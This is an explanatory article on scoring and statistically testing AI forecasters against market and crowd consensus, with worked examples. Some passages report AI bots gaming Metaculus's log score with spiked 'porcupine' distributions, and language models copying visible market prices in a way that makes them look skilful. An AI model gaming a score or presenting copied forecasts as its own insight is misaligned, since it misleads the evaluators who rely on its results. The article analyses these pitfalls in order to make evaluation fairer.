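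The same equation measures accuracy if q is the event's true probability instead of someone's belief. On the Brier score, an AI has a better expected score than the consensus exactly when its probability is closer to q. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) defines outperforming a market as having a better expected proper score than the market price, and adds that in most markets nobody can ever observe the true probability. Researchers have to average scores over many outcomes instead.

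A proper scoring rule guarantees that nobody can expect to beat the true probability, but it doesn't settle how to rank two forecasters who are both wrong. Different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Suppose an event has a 3% chance, a market that overprices longshots gives it 10%, and an AI gives it 0.1%. The table shows how much worse each scores, on average, than someone who reports 3%.

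| Forecast | Expected loss on the Brier score | Expected loss on the log score |
|---|---|---|
| Market, 10% | 0.0049 | 0.037 |
| AI, 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.073 |

The AI is better on the Brier score and worse on the log score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, relate such differences to decisions. People change what they do when a probability crosses the threshold at which they would act, for example by buying insurance. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. Because a biased consensus and an ill-informed AI are both imperfect, the result of a study that reports only one of these scores may depend on which one it reports.

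### Forecasts of a number

For numeric outcomes, forecasters can give a whole probability distribution instead of a single figure. The usual proper score for this is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Write F(x) for the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and y for the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was x or less and 0 otherwise. The formula treats every value of x as a yes/no question ("will the outcome be x or less?"), takes the Brier score for each and adds them up. An equivalent version is easier to interpret:

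CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast distribution. The score is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the outcome. A forecast of a single number has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

In the earnings example, suppose each forecaster adds a normal distribution around their figure, as wide as their errors around their average error: 1 cent for the two versions of the consensus and 1.12 cents for the AI. The average scores, in cents, are:

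| Forecast | Single figure | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| AI | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Corrected consensus | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Switching to a proper score for distributions hardly changes the comparison. The AI is still about 8% better than the raw consensus and 12% worse than the corrected one.

However, comparing scores across the two columns is a mistake. The AI's distribution (0.63) beats the corrected consensus as a single figure (0.80), even though the AI has less information. Analysts publish single figures, so a researcher who compares them with an AI's distributions on CRPS rewards the AI for stating its uncertainty, which nobody asked the analysts to do. A fairer test would first put a distribution around the consensus, based on its past errors.

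The log score also has a version for numeric forecasts, which uses the height of the forecast curve at the outcome. Some bots have exploited it in Metaculus tournaments. One question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, and Metaculus had set it up as if any decimal were possible. According to Metaculus, some bot makers put all their probability on narrow spikes at the whole numbers, a shape it calls a "porcupine distribution". The spikes make the curve higher at every possible outcome, which raises the score even though the bot has no better idea of how many aircraft Airbus will deliver. People can't easily do the same because they have to draw their curves on a screen.

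The bots were arguably being honest, since aircraft do come in whole numbers, and a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this. Gneiting and Raftery described the same problem at a forecasting challenge in 2005. They note that it disappears if the score uses cumulative probabilities, as CRPS does, or if forecasters can assign probability only to the possible values. Metaculus converted such questions to the second format.

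### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Forecasters can lower their Brier score by matching their probabilities to how often events happen, or by getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Murphy separated these contributions in 1973. Group the N forecasts by the probability stated. Group k has n_k forecasts of probability p_k, and a share o_k of its events happened. The share of all events that happened is o. Then

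Brier score = o(1 − o) + (1/N)·Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N)·Σ n_k(o_k − o)²

- Uncertainty, o(1 − o), depends only on the questions and is the same for everyone who answers them.
- Calibration error, which Murphy called reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies.
- Resolution, the part that the formula subtracts, measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the overall frequency. Someone who gives every question the same probability has a resolution of zero.

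Suppose a market gives 100 events a 70% chance and 83 of them happen, and gives another 100 events a 30% chance and 17 happen. The 83% is Le's estimate for political contracts that trade at 70 cents about a week before they resolve. A copier changes the market's 70% forecasts to 83% and its 30% forecasts to 17%, using no other information about the events. A better-informed AI also forecasts 70% and 30%, but it sorts the events slightly better, so 87 of the 100 events it puts at 70% happen, and 13 of the 100 it puts at 30%.

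| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.250 | 0.017 | 0.109 | 0.158 |
| Copier | 0.250 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.141 |
| Better-informed AI | 0.250 | 0.029 | 0.137 | 0.142 |

The copier improves on the market's Brier score by 0.017 per question without any new information about the events. Its resolution is the same as the market's because relabeling the groups doesn't move any event between them. The better-informed AI improves on the market by almost the same amount, so a table of Brier scores would make the two look equally good.

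Foresight Arena ranks AI agents partly by an "Alpha Score", the market's average Brier score minus the agent's. This is the average loss difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call a consistently positive Alpha Score strong evidence of "genuine informational edge", but their own formula allows another explanation:

Alpha Score = (AI's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's calibration error − AI's calibration error)

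For the copier, the first bracket is zero and the second is 0.017. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect the market's calibration error to be close to zero in an efficient market, so a copier would have nothing to gain. That seems to hold for most subjects. In Le's data, the calibration error is 0.001 or less in sports, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment.

Politics is the exception, at 0.024. Political prices are still the most accurate because their resolution is 0.147, compared with 0.057 to 0.087 elsewhere.

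The average gain from recalibration is normally smaller than the 0.017 in the example. If Le's slope of 1.83 applied at every price, the gain would be near its maximum at 70 cents, about 0.006 at 60 cents, 0.007 at 90 cents and zero at 50 cents. The political average of 0.024 is higher than the slope would produce at any price, so part of it must come from errors that the slope doesn't capture. In one band of political prices, the average error was over 31 percentage points. Le weights the figures by the number of contracts traded, so a few heavily traded elections may account for much of this.

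Le also measured these errors after the outcomes were known, whereas a real copier has to learn the correction from earlier markets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, tested such a correction on Manifold, where people can open markets about their own futures, such as whether they will go to the gym three times this week. In 6,150 of these markets, the final prices were on average 4.4 percentage points too high. A correction learned from earlier markets lowered the Brier score of later forecasts by only 1.5%.

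This is partly because the Brier score squares errors, so a bias of 4.4 points on every question adds only about 0.002. Chen and colleagues mainly blame poor resolution, meaning that the prices did not clearly separate the people who succeeded from those who failed. Recalibration can't supply that information. Beating these markets by 0.017 would therefore have been much better evidence of an AI's knowledge than beating the prices of political contracts by the same amount.

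Using another proper score doesn't remove the copier's advantage. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split between calibration and resolution beyond the Brier score. In the example, the copier gains an average of 0.045 per question on the log score.

### Subtracting the consensus's score or dividing by it

An AI's score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were, so researchers often report it relative to the consensus's score.

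Subtracting the consensus's score from the AI's keeps a proper scoring rule proper. The AI's report doesn't affect the consensus's score, so the report that gives the best expected score also gives the best expected difference. This assumes the AI can't move the consensus, which might not be true if it also trades in a small market.

The subtraction can't change the order of a leaderboard, however. Suppose every AI answers the same questions. Let C be the consensus's average Brier score and B_j the average Brier score of AI number j. Then

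average loss difference of AI j = C − B_j

C is the same for every AI, so ranking AIs by their "edge over the market" always gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) compared the two rankings on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and they matched exactly in every round. The edge ranking therefore doesn't show which AI knows most beyond the price.

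Which AIs score above or below zero depends on the baseline subtracted. The copier scores +0.017 against the raw price and zero against the corrected consensus. The AIs rank in the same order either way, but some that seemed to beat the humans may no longer do so against the corrected consensus.

Ranking AIs by Brier score can give a different order from ranking them by their margin over the market when they answer different questions. Suppose one AI answers easy questions and averages 0.05 where the market averages 0.04, while another answers hard questions and averages 0.20 where the market averages 0.22. The first has the better (lower) Brier score, but only the second beat the market. Vaticinus Research recommends estimating each question's difficulty from all the forecasters' scores and adjusting for it. After that adjustment, also subtracting the market's score doesn't change the ranking.

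Dividing by the baseline's score gives the Brier skill score:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (baseline's Brier score)

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who only matches the baseline. Meteorologists devised skill scores because the weather is easier to forecast in some places and seasons than in others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

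Suppose a contest calculates the skill score for a single question on which the market forecast is 70%. The market's Brier score will be 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The skill score divides the forecaster's Brier score by the market's, so an error of a given size lowers the skill score over five times as much if the event happens. A forecaster who agrees with the market therefore maximizes their expected skill score by reporting about 93% instead of 70%, which raises it from 0 to 0.43.

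Most benchmarks divide one average over many questions by another, which greatly reduces the problem because, as Murphy showed, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows. The choice of baseline usually matters more. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which describes a benchmark built on prediction-market questions, reports a skill score against a forecaster who always gives the share of questions that resolved "yes". In the example with 200 events, that baseline scores 0.25 and the market's skill score is 1 − 0.158/0.25, or 0.37. An AI that repeated the market's prices would also get 0.37 and look skilful, despite adding nothing to the consensus.

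Some contests compare AIs with the market by letting them trade, but trading profit isn't a proper score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives an example in which an event has a 60% chance, its contract costs 50 cents, and two forecasters say 45% and 90%. The first is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, but bets against the event and loses ten cents per contract on average. The second bets on the event and gains ten cents. The market's price is closer to the truth than either forecast, so a forecaster can profit from a market while having a worse Brier score than its price. With fixed stakes, profit depends only on which side of the price the forecast is on, as with directional accuracy.

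### Prizes for coming first

Ranking forecasters can bring back the incentive to misreport even when the underlying score is proper. Ranking by win rate does this because a forecaster can win most questions by submitting the crowd's probability, shifted slightly towards the likelier answer.

Prizes for the best average score have a similar effect. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as their own score. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe.

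*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the one with the better score. One believes an event has an 80% chance, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%, even though her expected Brier score gets worse.

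Andrew Landgraf reported doing this in a 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball games, which he won, on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. He said he modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Exaggerating forecasts is less likely to help an AI win as the number of questions grows, because the expected loss in score grows faster than the effect of luck. Exaggeration may still matter when many similar AIs compete for first place. It can also be hard to detect where market prices are too close to 50%, as in politics. There, a developer who made an AI's forecasts more extreme only to win would accidentally correct the consensus, and the AI would beat the market on a proper score.

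Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty the strictly best strategy. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters and a proper score R between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n)·(own R − average R of the others)

If R is 1 minus the Brier score, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. She does better by being honest, but the lottery barely favours accuracy. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.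 The method needs a bounded score, so it can't use the log score.

### How Metaculus scores forecasters

Metaculus has to make compromises to combine proper scores with rankings and prizes. Its baseline score is a log score rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns +100. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 80% can expect +28 from reporting 80%, +21 from reporting 90% and −34 from reporting 99%. The baseline is a 50% forecast, so a positive score doesn't mean that a forecaster beat the human consensus.

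In the earlier example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. If the event happens, their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −1.61. The first forecaster's peer score is 100 times the gap between −0.22 and the average of the other two log scores, or +83.7. The others get +40.5 and −124.2, and the three peer scores add up to zero. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed payments of this form. Such payments encourage honesty because forecasters can't change the average subtracted from their own score.

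A positive peer score doesn't show that a forecaster beat the consensus, either. The person who said 60% in the example gave exactly the median and earned +40.5, and would have scored zero if the event had not happened. Peer scores use the average of the members' scores as the baseline, and the consensus usually does better than that. Metaculus's community prediction has an average peer score of 14.8, so a forecaster facing the same crowd has to average more than 14.8 to beat it. Metaculus used to publish a "relative score" that compared each forecaster directly with the median of the others, but it began replacing this with the peer score in late 2023.

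Peer scores also depend on who else is competing. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, bots competed against other bots, and Metaculus warns that a good score there doesn't mean the same as a good score on the main site. The ten best bots' average scores, which ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, therefore can't be compared directly with the community prediction's 14.8.

For contests between two teams, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score:

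100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened, so a positive score favours the bots. On this scale, the copier in the example would beat the market by about 4.5 points per question. A team that could make the same correction on a quarter of its questions would gain about 1.1 points per question overall, compared with the professionals' lead of 1.25 points over the best bots in spring 2026.

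Timing can also undermine a proper score. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open. Some questions, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, can resolve early only as "yes". If the average covered only the time until such a question resolved, forecasters could gain by forecasting almost 100% at the start and lowering the number later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero.

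Prizes in Metaculus tournaments are proportional to the square of a forecaster's total peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. This condition is needed because the expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance, so forecasters can raise their expected prize by taking extra risks, such as exaggerating their forecasts. For a skilled forecaster, the squared expected value grows with the square of the number of questions, while the variance grows only in proportion to the number, so this incentive fades in long tournaments. It fades more slowly when questions are related, because one chance event can affect several of them, and Metaculus gives some questions less weight for this reason.

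## Does the AI add information to the consensus or repeat it?

Language models given a consensus forecast mostly repeat it, and in the largest measurement so far they added almost no information. Systems that search the news well probably add some, although part of their apparent contribution may come from correcting a bias in market prices.

### Copying the crowd

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that comparisons between AI and crowds can be circular. Researchers take many of their test questions from prediction platforms, which publish the crowd's forecast alongside the question. A model may have read that forecast in its training data or may find it with a search engine. If the model copies the forecast and matches human performance, the evaluation has only compared the crowd with itself.

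Traders on Manifold have been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Many explained their reasoning, so a model tested on this question could copy both the market's probability and the arguments for it. Copying also distorts comparisons between models, since one may have had access to more human forecasts than another.

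Paleka and colleagues argue that a good score doesn't rule out copying the crowd, though they don't prove that copying produced any particular result. Human forecasters can see the crowd's forecast too, but they have an incentive to beat it. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks measure an AI's edge over the crowd. Researchers could then openly give every model the past prices, because a model that only copied them would have no edge.

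### What models do with a price

ForecastBench includes the market's forecast in the prompts for models on its "tournament" leaderboard but not for those on its "baseline" leaderboard. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, autumn 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ranked first on the tournament's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

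The correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Prices range from near 0% to near 100%, so forecasts that differ from them by several points will still correlate closely with them. If the prices have a standard deviation of 35 points, unrelated adjustments with a standard deviation of about 4 points still give a correlation of 0.994. The median change of half a point is stronger evidence, because GPT-4.5 barely changed most prices.

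Copying also hid progress, because a model that copies the market price can't score better than the price, however capable it becomes. The best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by about 0.015 a year when they saw the price and by 0.036 a year when they didn't.

*The copier line* measures how much seeing the market price helps AI forecasters, using 30 runs in which ForecastBench's own models answered the same questions with and without it. The median run scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely above the 50 a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Seeing the price improved 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. But submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse.

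Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tried the same thing in *AIA Forecaster* with a stronger system, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Several AI agents research a question separately, a supervisor agent looks into their disagreements, and a formula then moves the result away from 50%. The table gives Brier scores on 76 of ForecastBench's market questions, where the market price alone scored 0.096.

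| Forecaster | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with its own news searches | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The model without search again did worse than the price it was given. The system with search beat the price without seeing it and did better still when given it, which suggests that the news and the price each contained information the other lacked. With only 76 questions, the margins are uncertain. The test also used past questions, and Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the search results revealed information from after the forecast date. They found that even pessimistic assumptions about these leaks changed the overall score by less than 1%.

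### The copier line

A copier's score makes a natural zero point for a leaderboard on which everyone can see the price. For each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. It then averages the differences, adds a constant C and converts the result to its index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average difference + C))

C, the market price's average Brier score over all the questions, was 0.0769 in August 2026. A forecaster whose probabilities equal the scoring price has an average difference of zero and an index of 72.26.

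However, ForecastBench records the price shown in the prompts when it builds the question set, ten days before forecasts are due, and scores forecasts against the price on the due date. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the prompt price 0.0843. Submitting the prompt price therefore raises the Brier score by about 0.0076 and lowers the index to 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93, which is the copier line.

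In August, 204 of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored at or below the copier line. The superforecasters' median scored 75.6. Cassi, the AI system that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July as the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, scored 76.6. Both scores are well above the line, but *The copier line* tested 527 entries against the price, and with that many tests a few will score above the line by luck alone.

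Bastani and colleagues point out that an AI with web access can also ignore the old price and look up the current one. If such an AI added no information, its score would be closer to 72.26 than to 70.93.

A copier who corrects for the market's usual bias can do better still. In one round, Vaticinus Research recalibrated the market prices and lowered their Brier score from 0.056 to 0.047. If that gain held for all of ForecastBench's questions, a copier who recalibrated the shown price would score about 72.5. The fairest zero point is the score of a corrected consensus, so it is probably a point or two above the published line.

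The copier line also changes as questions resolve. The version based on the due-date price fell from 76.3 in April to 72.3 in August because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market. An index score from one month therefore can't be compared with a copier line from another.

A forecast close to the market price doesn't show how an AI arrived at it. One anonymous system among the top 30 entries made 67% of its forecasts within half a point of the market price. It may have copied the prices, or done its own research and agreed with them. The superforecasters saw the prices as well, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

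### Testing whether one forecast encompasses another

One forecast encompasses another when the second adds no information to the first. The usual test combines the two and checks whether the second deserves any weight. Write c for the consensus, a for the AI's forecast and y for the outcome, and consider the combination (1 − λ)c + λa. The weight on the AI that gives the smallest squared error is

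λ = average of (y − c)(a − c) / average of (a − c)²

The numerator is positive when outcomes tend to fall on the AI's side of the consensus, with more weight on cases where the AI's forecast differs more from the consensus. If λ is zero, the consensus encompasses the AI's forecast.

In the earlier case, the consensus was $1.00, the AI forecast $1.12 and the company reported $1.05, so λ is (0.05 × 0.12)/0.12², or 0.42. Moving 42% of the way from the consensus to the AI's forecast gives $1.05. Any single case can be fitted perfectly, so λ is evidence that the AI adds information only if it stays positive over many cases. *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998) recommends testing directly whether the numerator averages zero, because the standard regression test finds added information too often when some errors are very large.

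A biased consensus can make this test misleading. The table applies the test to the earnings example, where the AI knows strictly less than the analysts. The last row shows a different AI, which lacks the same knowledge as the first but foresees part of what surprises the analysts. That part has a standard deviation of 0.4 cents.

| Consensus | AI | Consensus's squared error | AI's squared error | Best weight on the AI | Combination's squared error |
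|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Knows less | 1.45 | 1.25 | 64% | 1.16 |
| Corrected | Knows less | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Corrected | Foresees some surprises | 1.00 | 1.09 | 39% | 0.94 |

In the first row, the AI gets most of the weight and the combination beats both forecasts. The AI has no information that the analysts lack, but its forecast is unbiased, so mixing it in dilutes the consensus's bias. The third AI has a larger error than the corrected consensus, but combining the two still improves on the corrected consensus by 6%.

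Fair and Shiller (1989), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, used a regression that avoids this trap:

y − y₀ = α + β(c − y₀) + γ(a − y₀) + u

Here y₀ is the last known value, so the regression explains changes, and u is the unexplained part. The constant α absorbs any steady bias, and the weights β and γ don't have to add up to one. For the AI that knows less than the analysts, the regression gives β = 1, γ = 0 and α = 0.67, which is the size of the bias. A different steady bias would change only α. If γ differs from zero, the AI's forecast either contains information that the consensus lacks or corrects a bias too complicated for a constant and a slope to capture.

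### The gain in log-likelihood

For yes/no questions, the equivalent regression adds the AI's forecast to the formula for recalibrating a price:

logit(P(yes)) = β₀ + β₁·logit(price) + β₂·logit(AI's probability)

If β₂ is zero, the price encompasses the AI's forecast. β₂ is hard to estimate when the AI stays close to the price, because the regression can't separate the effects of two nearly identical predictors. Vaticinus Research ranked many AIs by their estimated β₂ on one half of the questions and again on the other half. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

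The gain in log-likelihood avoids the problem by asking how much better the regression fits with the AI's forecast than without it:

gain = (1/N) × [LL(price and AI) − LL(price only)]

LL is the log-likelihood, the sum over all N questions of the natural log of the probability that the fitted regression gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in nats.

Suppose a market gives 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 happen. An AI gives half of them an 80% chance, and 40 of those 50 happen. It gives the other half a 60% chance, and 30 of those 50 happen. A second set of 100 events, to which the market gives a 30% chance, mirrors the first.

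1. With only the price, the average log-likelihood is 0.7·ln(0.7) + 0.3·ln(0.3) = −0.611.
2. For the events where the AI is more confident than the market, it is 0.8·ln(0.8) + 0.2·ln(0.2) = −0.500. For the others it is 0.6·ln(0.6) + 0.4·ln(0.4) = −0.673. The average is −0.587.
3. The gain is −0.587 − (−0.611) = 0.024 nats per question.

The copier who turned the market's 70% into 83% and its 30% into 17% beat the market by 0.045 on the log score but gains nothing on this measure, because the price-only regression makes the same correction with its own intercept and slope. This measure therefore compares the AI with a corrected consensus, at least for biases that a slope and an intercept can describe.

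The estimate needs an adjustment for small samples. Adding a variable to a regression improves its fit to the data even if the variable is useless, and here the improvement averages 1/(2N) nats for N questions. That is 0.002 nats with 250 questions but 0.018 with 28, so an AI tested on few questions will seem to add more information than it does unless the researcher subtracts this amount.

### How much do models add?

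Vaticinus Research applied this measure to 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026, with about 371,000 resolved forecasts from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 generation. After the small-sample adjustment, the models added about 0.001 nats to the market price. A gain of that size would raise a 70% probability on the eventual outcome to about 70.1%. The gain did not grow over the two years. It was also near zero when Vaticinus Research fitted the regression on half of one round's questions and scored it on the other half.

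The same analysis includes 46 pairs of runs from 17 models, and the runs in each pair differed only in whether the model was given the price. Having the price improved the Brier score for all 17 models, typically by 0.033. The gain in log-likelihood stayed close to zero in both conditions, so the price made the models more accurate but no more useful to someone who already had it. In the July 2024 round, 14 of the 15 models with the best Brier scores had been given the price, and the price itself scored better than all 130 models.

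In that same round, 23 human superforecasters added about 0.09 nats each on average, enough to raise a 70% probability on the eventual outcome to about 77%. On the 56 market questions the superforecasters answered, the models' average contribution was slightly negative. The superforecasters' average was 0.087 nats higher than the models', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

The human figure comes from only this one round, and the confidence interval for the gap almost includes zero. Vaticinus Research also develops forecasting systems, so it has some incentive to show that ordinary models add nothing.

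The superforecasters also probably had newer information than the price they were measured against. On the 56 questions, Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 and the superforecasters' median 0.087. *The copier line*, using the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round, gives 0.100 and 0.083. Vaticinus Research most likely used the price shown in the prompts, which was ten days old by the time forecasts were due. Those ten days included the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. The superforecasters could read the news, while most of ForecastBench's own models could not. Against the newer price, the superforecasters' lead in Brier score falls from 0.044 to 0.017, so a good part of the 0.09 nats may reflect ten days of news rather than better judgement.

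If so, models that can search for news should add more. Vaticinus Research found a hint of this in the systems that outside teams submitted to ForecastBench. Those systems added 0.004 nats on average, but the effect nearly disappeared without the single best round. Vaticinus Research treats the idea that research matters more than model size as a hypothesis.

### A system that loses to the market but improves it

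The best evidence that an AI with good search adds information to the consensus comes from tests of the AIA Forecaster. Alur and colleagues tested it on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, with forecasts at five dates per market, or 1,610 questions in total. The market price had a Brier score of 0.111, better than the AI's 0.126. A weighted average with 67% on the price and 33% on the AI scored 0.106, better than either. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight runs from 12% to 47%, so the data are hard to reconcile with an AI that adds nothing. The interval may be too narrow if it treats the five forecasts for each market as independent, since they share one outcome.

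The improvement could still come partly from a bias in the price. The regression that Alur and colleagues used has no constant and forces the weights to add up to one, so it can't recalibrate the price. The first row of the earnings table shows how an AI can then get weight without knowing anything new. The AIA Forecaster's last step raises its odds to the power 1.73, which pushes its probabilities towards 0% and 100%. That is close to 1.83, the power that would correct Kalshi's political prices a few days before they resolve, according to Le's data. Averaging such forecasts with prices that are too close to 50% would improve on the prices even if the AI had only picked the same favourite as the market. Adding the AI to a recalibrated price would show how much of the gain remains.

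On the 76 older ForecastBench questions the result went the other way. The AI got 87% of the weight, and adding the price made its score slightly worse (0.079 against 0.075). But the AI had been given the price when it scored 0.075, so it had probably already used the information in the price. That price came from the prompts, so the AI may also have benefited from fresher news, as the superforecasters did.

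Alur and colleagues also ran the system on live markets in August 2025, so the outcomes could not have leaked into its forecasts. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but with so few questions the gap could be luck. Another 1,750 markets were still open, so they scored the AI against the market price instead of the outcome. The AI came closer to the price with search (0.052) than without it (0.091), which is reasonable evidence that search helps, since market prices are usually accurate. But an AI that copied the price would get a perfect score on this measure, and one that correctly spotted the market's mistakes would score worse for it.

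Profit is a tougher test, and Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as the final check on a forecasting system. A system that only repeats the market price has no reason to trade and makes nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes FutureSearch, a company that claims to be beating the stock market with AI forecasts. A full trading record would make such claims strong evidence, but companies that lose money this way rarely announce it. Even real profits can come from exploiting a known bias in prices rather than from new information.

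### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The newspaper gave the AI only information from before each decision and found that it did about as well as the market. This account comes from *Not So Fast* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work.

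Copying the consensus would also produce a tie, and the AI's explanations suggest that it did so. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from interest-rate futures as its starting points. The Financial Times concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. Good Judgment adds that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, including when traders overreact.

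The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers only about 14. That is too few to show that the AI adds nothing, and certainly too few to rank it against the superforecasters.

Superforecasters have a longer record on these decisions. According to Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, the Financial Times found them ahead of the futures market in 2023, 2024 and the part of 2025 covered by then. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* puts their average advantage at 30% in 2024–25.

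That record may also be partly due to market bias. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI dipped below 90% before it caught up. If markets routinely price near-certain decisions in the low 90s, anyone who rounds up to 100% will beat them at almost every meeting without knowing more about the Fed. When a surprise does come, that forecaster will get the worst possible Brier score, 1.

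## How do you test whether an AI is significantly better than the consensus?

You can test this by scoring the AI and the consensus on the same questions, taking the difference in their losses on each one, and checking whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would plausibly explain. A test is necessary because two forecasters almost never tie, even if they are equally good in the long run. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of inflation forecasts from a survey, with an average squared error of 1.80, and from bond prices, with 1.92. The survey's lower error doesn't by itself show that it is the better forecaster.

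### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists mostly use the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Its null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have the same expected loss. It works with squared error, absolute error, the Brier score or any other loss.

Suppose an AI and the analysts forecast one company's earnings two quarters ahead, for 12 quarters in a row. The loss differences on squared error, in square cents, are

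1.2, 0.8, −0.4, −0.6, 0.2, 1.0, 0.6, −0.8, −0.6, 0.4, 0.8, −0.2

The loss difference in quarter t is d_t, and a positive value means the AI had the smaller loss. T is the number of forecasts, here 12, and h is the number of periods ahead they are made, here 2.

1. Find the average: d̄ = 2.4/12 = 0.20. This is also the AI's average lead in the earnings example (1.45 − 1.25).
2. Find the variance, the average of (d_t − d̄)²: γ₀ = 0.447.
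3. Find the covariance between neighbouring quarters, γ₁ = (1/T)·Σ(d_t − d̄)(d_{t−1} − d̄) = 0.097. For longer horizons, do the same for quarters two apart, three apart and so on, up to h − 1.
4. Add them up to get the long-run variance: ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_{h−1}) = 0.447 + 2 × 0.097 = 0.64.
5. Compute the statistic: DM = √T · d̄/ω = 3.46 × 0.20/0.80 = 0.87.

The covariances matter because the forecasts overlap. A factory fire in the third quarter spoils both the third-quarter and fourth-quarter forecasts, since the forecasters made both before the fire. The 12 differences therefore contain less evidence than 12 unrelated ones would. Without the covariance, the statistic would be 1.04 instead of 0.87.

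In a long record, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution if the forecasters are equally good, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In a short record, it goes beyond ±1.96 too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, corrected this by changing the multiplier and taking the critical value from Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom:

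corrected statistic = √(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) · d̄/ω

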